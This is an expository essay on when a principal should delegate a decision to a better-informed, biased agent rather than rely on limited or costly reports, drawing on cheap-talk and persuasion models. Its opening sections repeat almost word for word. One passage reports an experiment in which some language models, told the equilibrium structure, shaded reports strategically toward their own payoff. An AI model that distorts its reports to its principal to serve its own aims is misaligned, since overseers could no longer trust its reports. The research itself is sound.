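# Limited and costly messages as a reason to delegate decisions to a better-informed agent

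## Hearing a report or handing over the decision

The person with the right to make a decision often knows less about it than someone else does. Economists call this person the principal and the better-informed party, which may be a person or a machine, the agent. The principal can keep the decision and choose after hearing the agent's report, or she can delegate it and let the agent choose, with or without limits. Economists have mostly explained which option she prefers by how far the agent's aims differ from hers. They have paid less attention to how much of the agent's knowledge a report can convey.

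Suppose a company's headquarters must set the budget for refitting one of its plants. The manager has run the plant for ten years. He knows which machines will last another winter, which big customer is thinking of leaving, and roughly how one problem affects the other. Headquarters asks for his view on a form that offers only "small", "medium" or "large", and he ticks "medium". Even if he answers honestly, headquarters will send an average medium budget to a plant that may need a different amount. If he set the budget himself, he could use everything he knows, including things he could not have put on any form. But managers tend to prefer big plants, so he might choose too large a budget. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) uses an empire-building manager of this kind to state the trade-off: delegation puts the agent's information to use but also lets him steer the decision toward his own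 interests.

### The standard example

Economists usually study this trade-off in one simple model. A fact, θ, lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. Only the agent sees θ. One of them then picks a number, y, as the action. The principal wants y to equal θ, and her loss is (y − θ)², so doubling the miss quadruples her loss. The agent wants y to equal θ + b, and its loss is (y − θ − b)². The agent's bias, b, is the gap between the action it wants and the action the principal wants, given the same facts. Both of them know b, and I take it to be positive here, so the agent always wants a higher action than the principal does.

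## Hearing a report or handing over the decision

The person with the right to make a decision is often not the one who knows most about it. Economists call this person the principal and the better-informed party, who may be a person or a machine, the agent. The principal can hear the agent's report and then choose, or she can delegate the decision by letting the agent choose, with or without limits. Economic theory has mostly explained her preference by how far the agent's aims differ from hers, but her preference can also depend on how much of the agent's knowledge a report can convey.

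Suppose a company's headquarters must set the budget for refitting one of its plants. The manager, who has run the plant for ten years, knows which machines will last another winter, which big customer is thinking of leaving, and roughly how one problem affects the other. Headquarters asks its plants to report on a form with three boxes, small, medium and large, and he ticks "medium". Even if he is honest, headquarters will send an average medium budget to a plant that needs something different. If headquarters let him set the figure himself, he could use everything he knows, including things he could not have put on any form. But managers tend to like big plants. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) uses an empire-building manager of this kind to show that delegation makes use of the agent's information but also lets him steer the decision toward his own interests.

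### The standard example

Economists usually work out this trade-off in one small model. A fact, θ, lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the agent sees θ. Either the agent or the principal then picks a number y as the action. The principal wants the action to equal θ, and her loss is (y − θ)², which is small for small misses and grows quickly for large ones. The agent wants the action to equal θ + b, and its loss is (y − θ − b)². The agent's bias, b, is the gap between the actions the two would want given the same facts. Both parties know b. Here b is positive, so the agent always wants a somewhat higher action than the principal does.

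The two parties therefore agree on the direction and disagree on the level. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of central bankers, who all favor lower interest rates when the economy weakens, though some want lower rates than others whatever the state of the economy. The same lecture points out that the real state of an economy has many dimensions, and θ represents only the decision that would suit the principal best if she knew all of them. This simplification hides how much harder it is to report what someone has learned from ten years of running a plant than to report a single number.

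If the principal delegates, the agent chooses θ + b. This misses the principal's ideal by b whatever the value of θ, so her loss is b².

Without a report, the principal's best choice is 1/2, the middle of the range. Her expected loss is the average of (θ − 1/2)² over all values of θ, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. More generally, a principal who knows only that the fact lies in an interval of width w picks the midpoint and loses w²/12 on average, so a report helps her by narrowing the interval.

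### What free messages can carry

The simplest kind of report is cheap talk, which means messages that take no money or effort to send, bind no one and cannot be checked. Sobel (2013) notes in *Giving and Receiving Advice* that an employer who believes whatever workers say about their productivity encourages them to exaggerate. Similarly, in the standard example, a strategic agent is one that picks whichever message serves its own aim. If the principal believes every number she hears, this agent will see a fact of 0.3, add its bias of 0.1 and report 0.4. If she learns to subtract 0.1, the agent learns to add 0.2, so exact reports cannot remain credible.

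Rougher reports can survive. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in equilibrium, where neither party gains by changing its own behavior, the agent in effect sorts the possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval the fact lies in. (Their original proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum*, repaired; the theorem stands.)

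Intervals work where exact numbers fail because they leave the agent no way to exaggerate slightly. Suppose the bias b is 0.05 and the agent can say only "low", for facts below t, or "high", for facts above it. The principal chooses t/2 on hearing "low" and (1 + t)/2 on hearing "high". For this dividing line to hold, an agent who sees exactly t must be indifferent between the messages, so its ideal action, t + b, must lie halfway between her two responses. This gives t = 1/2 − 2b = 0.4, so the principal's actions are 0.2 and 0.7. An agent who sees 0.39 would like 0.44, but "high" would overshoot to 0.7. Since 0.2 is closer, it truthfully says "low".

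With more messages the same condition must hold at every dividing line, and it forces each interval to be 4b wider than the one below it. (The agent's upward bias makes claims of high values less believable, so the high intervals have to be vaguer.) If the lowest of N intervals has width w, the widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, and this sum must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, N intervals can exist only if

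2N(N − 1)b < 1.

With a bias of 0.05, the agent's messages can distinguish at most three intervals, however many words are available. When the bias reaches 1/4, the messages can't distinguish even two intervals, so they convey no information.

The principal's expected loss with N intervals is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

*Delegation in Teams* (Arve and Honryo, 2025) gives this formula for a fact spread over a range of any length. It comes from multiplying the chance that the fact falls in each interval by the square of that interval's width divided by 12, then adding up the results. The first term is the loss from N equal intervals, and the second is the extra loss when the intervals are unequal.

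There is also always an equilibrium in which messages convey no information, because if the principal ignores every message, the agent may as well send the same one each time. Crawford and Sobel showed that before the agent learns the fact, both parties expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals. Economists usually assume that the parties reach this equilibrium, which favors communication in a comparison with delegation.

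### Delegation against cheap talk

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) found that even under these assumptions, which are generous to communication, the principal prefers delegating to hearing a report as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty.

In the standard example the proof takes a few lines. Subtract the loss from delegation, b², from the loss with N intervals:

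1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 4)/3.

For two intervals, the second term is zero and the difference is 1/48. For three or more, both terms are positive. So delegation beats every informative report. When the report carries no information (N = 1), the principal compares b² with 1/12, and delegation is still better if b is below 1/(2√3), about 0.289.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Loss with the best report | Loss from delegating |
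|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0729 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

The row for 0.27 is unusual because the principal should not believe anything the agent says about the fact but should still let it decide.

The size of the gap at small biases comes from how the two losses grow. Arve and Honryo show that the loss from cheap talk rises roughly in proportion to the bias. It never exceeds b/3, and its slope never falls below 1/6 while any communication is possible. The loss from delegation rises with the square of the bias, so it is much smaller when the bias is small. The 0.289 is the standard deviation of the fact, so if the fact ranged over an interval twice as long, the principal would tolerate twice the bias.

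*Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, interprets Dessein's condition as requiring that the agent's preferences be close enough to the principal's for delegation to be safe. That is a fair reading, but how close is enough depends on what the principal would do without delegation. She should be willing to accept more bias in the agent when the report she would otherwise rely on is poor.

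In the comparison so far, the manager has complete freedom. Headquarters might do better by setting a ceiling on the manager's budget. In the standard example, the best ceiling is 1 − b, which cuts the loss from b² to b² − 4b³/3. At a bias of 0.1, the loss falls only slightly, from 0.0100 to about 0.0087. At 0.3, it falls from 0.090 to 0.054, well below the 0.083 from deciding blind, which reverses the result in the last row of the table. The threshold of 0.289 therefore applies only to delegation without limits. With the right ceiling, delegation beats deciding blind for any bias below 1/2.

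To choose that ceiling, the principal needs to know how likely the various facts are. *Delegation without Priors* studies a principal who doesn't reliably know this, so she picks the rule that minimizes her largest possible regret, and she may set the agent's limits at random. A veto is less useful than a ceiling. Dessein found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A ceiling is set before the agent proposes anything, but a principal with a veto judges each proposal as it arrives, so the agent must again persuade her.

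Under some changes to the model, the principal does better by keeping the decision. Suppose two agents each know a separate, equally important part of the facts, and their biases are 1/24 in opposite directions. If the principal keeps the decision, she loses a total of 1/36 from imperfect communication with the two agents. If she delegates to one of them, that agent must learn the other's part by cheap talk. Because their biases differ by 1/12, this alone loses her 1/36, and the deciding agent's bias adds to the loss. Arve and Honryo use this case to show that Dessein's result does not carry over directly to teams.

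Communication can outperform delegation when the agent chooses what to learn. In Deimen and Szalay's (2019) *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert with the right to decide learns what is best for himself and does it. If he can only advise, he knows that the principal will discount self-serving information, and in some settings this leads him to gather information that is equally useful to both. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds another exception in hierarchies, where a junior official reports to a minister through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior's filtering makes the junior more willing to reveal what he knows, and for some range of disagreement delegation does strictly worse than communication.

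### Two reasons a report loses information

So far, the agent has had as many messages as there are facts, sending them has been free, and they have arrived intact. The principal still learns only which interval the fact lies in, and her entire loss comes from the agent's incentive to shade the report. This is the incentive loss, and it goes to zero as the bias goes to zero.

Suppose the manager with three boxes is an honest agent, meaning that he reports truthfully whatever his bias, but would follow his bias if he made the decision. The boxes work best when they split the range into thirds. The principal then loses (1/3)²/12, or about 0.0093, even if the manager's bias is zero. This is the message loss, which is what the principal loses because the report cannot convey everything the agent knows.

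An honest manager limited to three boxes and a strategic agent can look much alike to the principal. A strategic agent with a bias of 0.05 and unlimited words will also, in effect, use three messages, with intervals of width 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53, and the principal loses 0.0159. A more like-minded agent would reduce the loss from strategic reporting, and a longer form would reduce the loss from the honest manager's reports. Neither remedy would help in the other case. When an agent is both strategic and short of messages, the two losses do not simply add up, because a cap on the number of messages also changes which lies are available.

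Delegation also reduces the two losses for different reasons. It removes the incentive loss because the principal cannot otherwise commit to how she will use the agent's report. If she could promise to choose θ + b whenever the agent reported θ, he would have no reason to lie, and she would get the same outcome as under delegation. The revelation principle states this equivalence in general form. With three boxes, such a promise would not help because the manager cannot tell her which budget is right, so the only way to get his knowledge into the decision is to let him choose.

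A report can fall short in several ways. The form may allow only a few different messages, and their number, K, is called the vocabulary size. Channel capacity, the most information in bits that can pass from agent to principal for one decision, may be limited instead. Eight equally likely messages carry three bits, but an agent limited to three bits could also have more than eight messages if it used most of them rarely. A report may also have room for only a few issues, describing the machines exactly, for example, and leaving the principal to guess about the customers. Writing and reading take effort, and once the agent has to work harder to say more, its messages are no longer cheap talk in the strict sense. Finally, a message may arrive garbled or the principal may misread it, so she has to allow for the chance that "medium" was originally "large".

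## What a cap on the number of messages changes

If headquarters adds boxes to its form, the manager can describe his plant more precisely. Whether that should affect who sets the budget depends on how he fills in the form. In the standard example, the calculation gives different results for an unbiased agent, a strategic agent with a bias, and an honest agent with the same bias. Suppose each can send K different messages.

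### An agent with no bias

An agent with no bias wants what the principal wants, so it uses the K messages in whatever way helps her most. A message that covers an interval of width w comes up with probability w and then costs her w²/12 on average, so it adds w³/12 to her expected loss. Cubes grow quickly, which means that widening one interval costs her more than narrowing another saves. The best division therefore has K equal intervals, and her loss is

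K × (1/K)³/12 = 1/(12K²).

A second message cuts the loss from 0.0833 to 0.0208, and a third cuts it to 0.0093. With ten messages, the loss is 0.0008. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) finds diminishing returns to extra messages in a different model, where the sender commits in advance to how it will use them.

If the principal delegates, she loses nothing, because the agent chooses θ exactly. Delegation is therefore better under any finite cap, but with a hundred messages its advantage is below 0.00001, so almost any inconvenience in handing over the decision would outweigh it.

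### A strategic agent

A strategic agent may leave much of its vocabulary unused. With a bias of 0.05 it can use only three messages, so a cap of four or more changes nothing. With a tighter cap the principal's losses are:

- three messages: 1/108 + 0.05² × 8/3 = 0.0159
- two messages: 1/48 + 0.05² = 0.0233
- one message, which amounts to no report: 1/12 = 0.0833

Delegation gives the principal a loss of 0.05² = 0.0025. Tightening the cap from three messages to one raises her gain from delegating from 0.0134 to 0.0808, but she would delegate even with three messages.

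A cap doesn't change her choice at any other bias either. Below 1/4, she already prefers delegation to the best report possible with unlimited messages, so a cap can only worsen an option she has rejected. Above 1/4, the agent's messages convey nothing even without a cap, so adding one has no effect. She stops delegating at a bias of about 0.289, which is above 1/4, so this threshold is the same for every K.

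When the number of messages is capped, a mediator who sometimes scrambles them does not always help. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes Ganguly and Ray's result that a mediator who receives N possible messages and makes N possible recommendations cannot improve on the ordinary equilibrium with N intervals if the bias is below a bound that depends on N.

Limiting what the agent knows has a very different effect from limiting what it can say. *Informational control and organizational design* (Ivanov, 2010) showed that if the principal can restrict the precision of the agent's information, communication can beat delegation to a perfectly informed agent, even when their preferences are close. Suppose the agent has a bias of 0.05 and learns only which of nine equal intervals contains the fact. If it tells the truth, the principal's action is 0.05 below the one the agent wants.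 If it names the next interval up, her action rises by 0.111 and overshoots by 0.061, so the agent tells the truth. The principal then loses 1/972, or about 0.0010, which is less than half of what she loses by delegating to a fully informed agent. Given nine boxes to tick, a manager who knows the exact fact would in effect use only three, while one who sees only nine grades would use all nine.

### When delegating has a cost

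Handing over a decision can cost something even if the agent shares all the principal's aims. Headquarters may have to train the manager in budgeting or pay for an audit of what he spends. Let d be a fixed cost of this kind, measured in the same units as the losses. (*Axiomatic Foundations of Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) has a more general model, in which the principal pays a cost to make use of the agent's beliefs and tastes, and the cost need not be fixed.)

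The principal now delegates only if b² + d is smaller than her loss from the report. When the strategic agent uses n messages, d must be smaller than the gap between the two losses found earlier,

1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 4)/3.

For a bias of 0.05, this limit is 0.0134 with three messages, 0.0208 with two and 0.0808 with one. If d is 0.015, the principal keeps the decision when the agent can use three messages but delegates when it can use only two. If delegation is free, she delegates in both cases.

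A cap on messages leads the principal to delegate also to the agents whose aims are closest to hers, whose reports she would otherwise rely on. With unlimited messages and d = 0.015, she delegates only if the bias is between about 0.059 and 0.261. An agent with a smaller bias reports so well that she does better by listening than by delegating and incurring d. With a cap of two messages, her gain from delegating, before subtracting d, is 1/48, or about 0.0208, at every bias below 1/4. This exceeds d, so she delegates to every agent with a bias up to about 0.261. That upper limit is the same with or without the cap, because an agent with that bias can't credibly communicate anything in either case.

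If d is larger than 1/48, the principal never delegates to a strategic agent who can send two or more messages, whatever the agent's bias. The principal may still delegate if the agent can't send a report at all. If d is 0.03, for example, it does so whenever the bias is below 0.231.

### An honest agent

Whatever its bias, an honest agent's report costs the principal 1/(12K²), the same as an unbiased agent's. Delegating to it costs her b², so she should delegate only if

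b < 1/(2√3 K), or about 0.289/K.

The principal delegates to a strategic agent if the agent's bias is below 0.289, however many messages are available. If the agent reports honestly, the limit is 0.289/K, where K is the number of messages, so it halves when a second message becomes available and keeps falling as K grows. With a bias of 0.05, the principal delegates to an honest agent if there are at most five messages.

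| Messages allowed (K) | Loss from an honest report | Loss from a strategic report (b = 0.05) | Loss from delegating (b = 0.05) | Better choice if the agent is honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0025 | Delegate |
| 2 | 0.0208 | 0.0233 | 0.0025 | Delegate |
| 3 | 0.0093 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | Delegate |
| 4 | 0.0052 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | Delegate |
| 5 | 0.0033 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | Delegate |
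| 6 | 0.0023 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | Keep |

Once a sixth message is available, the principal does better to keep the decision. Her loss is then 0.00231, compared with 0.00250 if she delegates without restriction and 0.00233 if she delegates with the best ceiling on the agent's choice. With an honest agent, she would delegate with up to 28 messages if the bias were 0.01, but with no more than two if it were 0.10.

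How far all this matters in practice depends on whether biased agents report honestly. Evidence from language models suggests that some come close. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the role of the agent in the standard example. Each model saw the fact, its own bias and the payoff rule, and wrote a short message to the principal. The experimenters measured how much information about the fact survived in the messages, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). At a bias of 0.12, the best strategic equilibrium would score 0.18, and the models scored 0.82 on average. (The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often.)

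In most messages, the models added their bias to the fact and reported the sum. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of θ + b. These reports are inflated, but a principal who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the fact, so they are as useful to her as honest ones. If she instead acts on the number as reported, the action is the same as under delegation.

Telling the models to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference, but when they were told how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages. At least some of them can therefore play the strategic agent when given this hint, so I would not treat their openness as a fixed trait. Hasani Balyani and colleagues also let the models write whatever they liked, so the results don't show how the same models would use a form with three boxes.

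People, too, reveal more than the theory predicts. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* tested whether this happened only because experiments limited people to sending numbers, and found that it persisted when they could write free text.

A fully strategic agent can also have a reason to reveal everything. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) considers a financial adviser who cannot tell whether an investor is sophisticated or will follow the advice literally. If a share p of investors are sophisticated, then in one equilibrium the adviser reports θ + b/(1 − p). With a bias of 0.05 and half the investors naive, he adds 0.10 to the truth. The sophisticated investors subtract 0.10 and lose nothing. The naive ones follow the inflated number and lose 0.01 each, four times what they would lose if everyone were naive. Unlike in the standard example, the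 adviser eventually stops gaining from further exaggeration, because it would push the naive investors further than he wants.

With this kind of agent, sophisticated principals are in nearly the same position as with an honest one, and they have good reason to want a vocabulary large enough to express exact numbers.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Sometimes headquarters only has to decide whether to refit the plant at all. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, studied such decisions, in which a biased agent has evidence about a project's quality and a principal with no information of her own accepts or rejects the project. They found that two messages are enough, and that delegating the decision leads to the same outcome as relying on the agent's report whenever that report is informative.

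Suppose a good project earns headquarters 1, a bad one costs it 1, and rejecting the project earns nothing. The manager shares these payoffs but gets an extra 0.25 from a good project. Headquarters wants to accept any project with at least a 50% chance of being good, while the manager wants to accept any project with at least about a 44% chance.

The manager accepts every project with more than a 44% chance of being good if headquarters delegates, and he recommends the same projects if it asks for his advice. Headquarters would like to reject the projects between 44% and 50%, but it cannot tell which ones they are. Under the simplest assumptions about evidence in *Accept or Reject?*, and with a 40% chance that a project is good before the manager looks at it, the projects he recommends have on average a 69% chance of being good, so headquarters does better by accepting them all than by rejecting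 them all.

A third message, "borderline", would not help. If headquarters rejected projects with that label, the manager would never use it for a project he wanted. If headquarters accepted them, "borderline" would have the same effect as "accept". Garfagnini and colleagues proved more generally that for any informative equilibrium with more than two messages, there is another with only two that gives both parties the same payoffs.

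In the standard example, the principal can correct for the agent's bias by adjusting her action slightly, so her actions are right on average and she loses only precision. She can't do this when she must either accept or reject a project, so the agent's bias affects the decision as much as if he made it himself.

Since the outcomes are identical, even a tiny fixed cost of delegating makes headquarters keep the decision. Headquarters also keeps it when the manager's bias is large enough, if it would reject the project without advice. With the numbers above, the manager's recommendations remain credible until his extra gain from a good project reaches 5, when he would accept any project with more than a one-in-seven chance of being good. Beyond that point, headquarters ignores him and rejects everything, which it prefers to letting him decide.

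An honest manager would say "accept" only when the chance was at least 50%. Headquarters would then make the same decision it would have made with all his evidence, so it would do better to keep the decision than to delegate it whenever his bias would affect his choices. More generally, an honest agent who can name the principal's best action needs only as many messages as there are actions. The standard example has infinitely many actions, so no finite number of messages is enough.

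The match between recommending and deciding can extend to more than two actions. In Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues' (2022) *Optimally Biased Expertise*, an agent whose initial beliefs differ from the principal's pays to learn about the facts, then chooses among several actions. The same outcome is possible whether the agent decides or only recommends, although the recommendation game also has other equilibria.

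The match no longer holds when headquarters has evidence of its own. It might look at that evidence first and delegate only the doubtful cases. Garfagnini and colleagues showed that a report with two messages does as well as this kind of delegation, and that a report with three can do better. If the manager sends a middling message, headquarters accepts when its own evidence is fairly good and rejects when it isn't. The manager can't be sure which will happen, so the message is useful to him. In this case, allowing more messages can lead headquarters to keep the decision even though the manager is strategic.

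### Other spreads and other losses

An unbiased agent who knows the fact chooses the principal's ideal action, so delegating to that agent causes no loss under any distribution of facts and any sensible measure of loss. The figure 1/(12K²), however, is specific to a uniform distribution and squared losses.

If the agent is honest and the principal's loss is simply the size of the miss, the general pattern still holds but the switching point moves. A report with K equal intervals gives her an average loss of 1/(4K), and delegation gives her a loss of b. She therefore delegates if b is below 0.25/K, compared with the earlier limit of 0.289/K. With a bias of 0.05, she delegates if the agent has up to four messages, is indifferent at five, and keeps the decision at six or more.

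The effect is similar if the fact follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) instead of an even spread. With squared losses and no report, the principal delegates to an agent whose bias is below one standard deviation. An honest report with two messages, "above average" and "below average", lowers that limit to 0.60 standard deviations. With an even spread, the same report would halve the limit.

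The results for the strategic agent depend more on the model's assumptions. At a bias of 0.05, the agent can use only three messages, partly because the facts are limited to the range from 0 to 1. *Signaling Games for Log-Concave Distributions* (Kazıklı, Sarıtaş and colleagues, 2020) studies a broad family of single-peaked distributions. It finds that when the facts have no upper or lower limit, as in a normal distribution, there is exactly one equilibrium for every finite number of messages, whatever the bias. Each additional message lowers both parties' losses, so any finite cap leaves the principal worse off, even with a very biased agent.

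When the range of possible facts is unlimited on only one side, the direction of the agent's bias can affect how many messages the agent can use. *On the Number of Bins in Equilibria for Signaling Games* (2019) examined the exponential distribution, in which values start at zero and larger values are steadily less likely. An agent who wants a higher action than the principal can use only a limited number of messages, while one who wants a lower action can use infinitely many.

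The finding that a cap never moves the threshold for a strategic agent also depends on the even spread. If the fact is normally distributed and the agent's bias is exactly one standard deviation, the principal is indifferent between delegating and deciding without a report. If the agent can choose between two messages, the equilibrium conditions given by Kazıklı and colleagues imply that it says "low" only for about the lowest 1% of facts. That message reduces the principal's loss from deciding herself by about 7%, which is enough to make her keep the decision. The bias at which she stops delegating falls slightly, from 1 standard deviation to about 0.955, whereas in the standard example it did not change. Dessein's result that delegation is better when the bias is small holds much more widely than the claim that delegation beats every informative report.

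## How scarce messages are divided among the possible facts

Equal intervals are the best use of a few messages when every fact is equally likely, but problems at a plant rarely are. If the manager replaces a worn belt every month and finds a cracked foundation once in twenty years, a form with three boxes shouldn't give each problem its own box. A better division of the same boxes gives the principal more reason to keep the decision.

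### Precise words for common problems

Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, model a salesman who meets clients and an engineer who solves their problems. The two have the same aims, but they can learn only K words. Each word stands for a group of problems, and the engineer has to search that group for the client's problem. If word k is used with probability pₖ and covers nₖ problems, and searching n problems costs d(n), the expected cost is the sum of pₖ × d(nₖ) over all words.

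The best code has narrow words for frequent problems and broad words for rare ones. Suppose instead that a broad word covered a more frequent problem than a narrow word did. Swapping the two problems would leave each word covering the same number of problems, but the engineer would hear the narrow word more often, so his expected cost would fall.

Suppose a plant has six possible problems, with probabilities of 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 6% and 4%. The form has three boxes, and the effort of a search equals the number of problems in the box.

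| How the boxes divide the problems | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Most common alone, next two together, three rarest together | 1.80 |
| Three pairs, in order of frequency | 2.00 |
| Two most common each alone, other four together | 2.05 |
| Three most common together, next two together, rarest alone | 2.76 |

The first division is the best possible. If all six problems were equally likely, the best would be three pairs, at a cost of 2. Since even an exact message costs 1, vagueness costs headquarters 0.8 at the plant with a few common problems and 1.0 at the unpredictable one. An unbiased manager who made the decision himself would save headquarters this amount, so it has more reason to delegate at the unpredictable plant. (In the original model the salesman can't take over, because only the engineer knows how to solve the problems.)

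Crémer and colleagues proved a general version of this comparison. Going from K words to perfect communication saves more when problems are hard to predict, while going from one word to K words saves more when a few problems account for most cases.

### Facts with several parts

A manager who knows about both machines and customers has to describe a point on a map rather than on a line. *Voronoi Languages* (Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel, 2009) shows how two parties with identical aims divide such a map among a few words. Each word has a prototype, the action the principal takes when she hears it. The language is an equilibrium when the agent sends the word whose prototype is nearest to the fact, and the principal sets each prototype at the average of the facts for which the agent uses that word. The resulting regions have straight edges, and if two facts share a word, so does every fact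 between them.

When the facts are spread evenly along a line, the only such language that uses all the words divides the line into equal intervals. On a map there can be several. In a square with sides of length 1, where every point is equally likely and the loss is the squared distance between the action and the fact, the principal loses 1/6 (0.167) without a report. With two words, the parties can cut the square down the middle, which leaves a loss of 5/48 (0.104), or along a diagonal, which leaves 1/9 (0.111). The diagonal is worse, but neither party can improve on it alone.

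Jäger and colleagues then asked which languages would survive if people gradually copied whatever worked better. On the square, the diagonal language does not survive small deviations. On a rectangle, a bad language can persist. If the sides are 1 and 0.9, cutting the longer side in half leaves a loss of 0.088, while cutting the shorter side in half leaves 0.100, and both languages are stable. A firm could therefore keep using a form that describes the less uncertain of two issues, even though everyone would prefer one that describes the more uncertain issue.

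Two messages also describe the facts less precisely when there are two facts instead of one. If an honest agent has the same bias b on both facts, the principal loses 2b² by delegating, and she should delegate if b is below 0.228. With two messages about a single fact, the limit was 0.144.

All this assumes that the sender and receiver have the same interests. Förster and Riedel, in *Distorted Voronoi languages*, added a conflict of interest to the same setting. They found that the languages still exist in distorted form when the conflict is small, but that when it is large, there may be no language that conveys any information.

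Asking several people can help make up for a small vocabulary, but how much it helps depends on how they assign meanings to their messages. Suppose two honest managers both know the fact in the standard example, and each can send one of two messages. Their four combinations can identify four equal intervals, which gives a loss of 0.0052. To do this, one manager could say whether the fact is in the lower or upper half. The other would then need one word for the first and third quarters and a different word for the second and fourth, which makes his message nearly useless on its own. If each manager instead divides the range at a single point, the principal can distinguish at most three intervals, and her loss is 0.0093. With ten managers, the first method can distinguish 1,024 intervals and the second at most 11.

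Rodriguez studied this problem for facts with many parts and senders who share the same aims. He found that senders generally can't communicate efficiently through languages with natural properties. According to the abstract that CEDE (2025), an economics research center in Colombia, published for his seminar there, efficient communication requires senders to use words differently from one another. Single messages must also have scattered meanings that make sense only in combination, so coordinating is delicate. Delegating to one well-informed manager avoids that problem, but his bias then affects the decision.

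### From messages to bits

When a decision has many parts, bits are easier to count than messages. R bits allow 2ᴿ messages, so an honest R-bit report about one fact leaves the principal with a loss of 2^(−2R)/12. One more bit doubles the number of messages, which cuts her loss to a quarter and halves the largest bias she should accept in an agent.

Now suppose a decision has n independent parts, each like the fact in the standard example, and the agent has the same bias b in each. If the parties share R bits evenly among the parts, the loss per part is

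2^(−2R/n)/12.

Delegation costs b² per part, so it is the better choice as long as

R < (n/2) × log₂(1/(12b²)).

| Bias in each part | Bits needed per part to keep the decision | Bits needed for 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.53 | 530 |
| 0.10 | 1.53 | 1,530 |
| 0.05 | 2.53 | 2,530 |
| 0.01 | 4.85 | 4,850 |

At a bias of 0.05, a principal with a thousand decisions to make needs about 2,530 bits from an honest agent before she should keep them all herself. A computer can easily send that much (316 bytes), but people read far more slowly than computers transmit.

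These figures are slightly too high, because the agent can save bits by describing several parts together. Jäger and colleagues showed that with many words and two-part facts, hexagonal regions leave about 4% less loss than the square regions produced by reporting on each part separately. The saving grows with more parts, but information theory limits it to about a quarter of a bit per part. At a bias of 0.05, the true threshold for 1,000 parts therefore can't be lower than about 2,275 bits.

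If a strategic agent with the same bias reports on each part separately, it never reaches the threshold, because the three messages it can use for each part carry only about 1.4 bits.

The formula compares keeping every part of the decision with delegating every part, but a principal who can split the decision may do better than either. Suppose she has 1,000 bits for 1,000 parts and an honest agent with a bias of 0.05. Her total loss is 2.5 if she delegates everything and 20.8 if she keeps everything and uses one bit per part. If she keeps 250 parts, uses four bits for each and delegates the other 750, her total loss is 1.96.

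Dividing the bits equally is also wrong when the parts differ. Suppose one part ranges over an interval of width 4, the other over an interval of width 1, and four bits are available. Giving each part two bits leaves a total loss of 0.089, while giving the wide part three and the narrow part one reduces the loss to 0.042.

### Agents who commit to a reporting rule

A biased agent can sometimes commit to a reporting rule before it learns the facts, as a testing laboratory does when it publishes its pass mark in advance. The principal then knows what each message means, but the agent still chooses the rule that suits it best. Economists call this Bayesian persuasion.

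Le Treust and Tomala (2017), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, describe a firm that wants investors to approve as many of its projects as possible. Half the projects are good. The investors gain 1 from approving a good project and lose 7 from approving a bad one, so they approve a project only if the probability that it is good is at least 7/8. With no limit on messages, the firm recommends every good project and one in seven of the bad ones. A recommended project is then good with probability 7/8, and the investors approve 57% of all projects.

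Now suppose the firm has time for only half as many two-way messages as it has projects. If it spends them on half the projects and ignores the rest, it wins approval for 29% of all projects. If it instead uses one message to describe each pair of projects, it can win approval for 33%. It always recommends a pair of good projects, never recommends a pair of bad ones, and recommends a mixed pair one time in six, so each project in a recommended pair is again good with probability 7/8. By describing projects in larger groups, the firm can bring the share approved as close as it likes to 52%, but not above it.

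The 52% comes from a general theorem. If the firm can use a channel k times for n problems, its average payoff can't exceed what it would get from the best reporting rule that conveys at most k/n times the channel's capacity, in bits, about each problem. Le Treust and Tomala proved that the firm can approach this limit when the number of problems is large. The limit is the same whether capacity is low because messages are few or because noise corrupts them.

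The investors get nothing from the extra capacity, because every one of these rules leaves them only just willing to approve, with an expected gain of zero. An honest firm that reported on half the projects would earn them 0.25 per project. The committed firm would also stop using extra capacity at about 0.69 bits per project, although revealing everything takes one bit. Delegation would be much worse for the investors, because the firm would approve every project and they would lose 3 per project on average.

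*Persuasion with Coarse Communication* limits the number of messages available for a single decision. Loan officers face this limit when they summarize a borrower with one of their bank's internal grades. A 1998 survey of the fifty largest US banks, cited in the paper, found a median of five grades for acceptable loans. The paper proves that, with the agent's worst possible payoff set to zero, adding a message to the k it already has can raise its payoff by at most a fraction 2/(k − 1). A fourth message can therefore at most double the payoff, and an eleventh can raise it by at most 22%.

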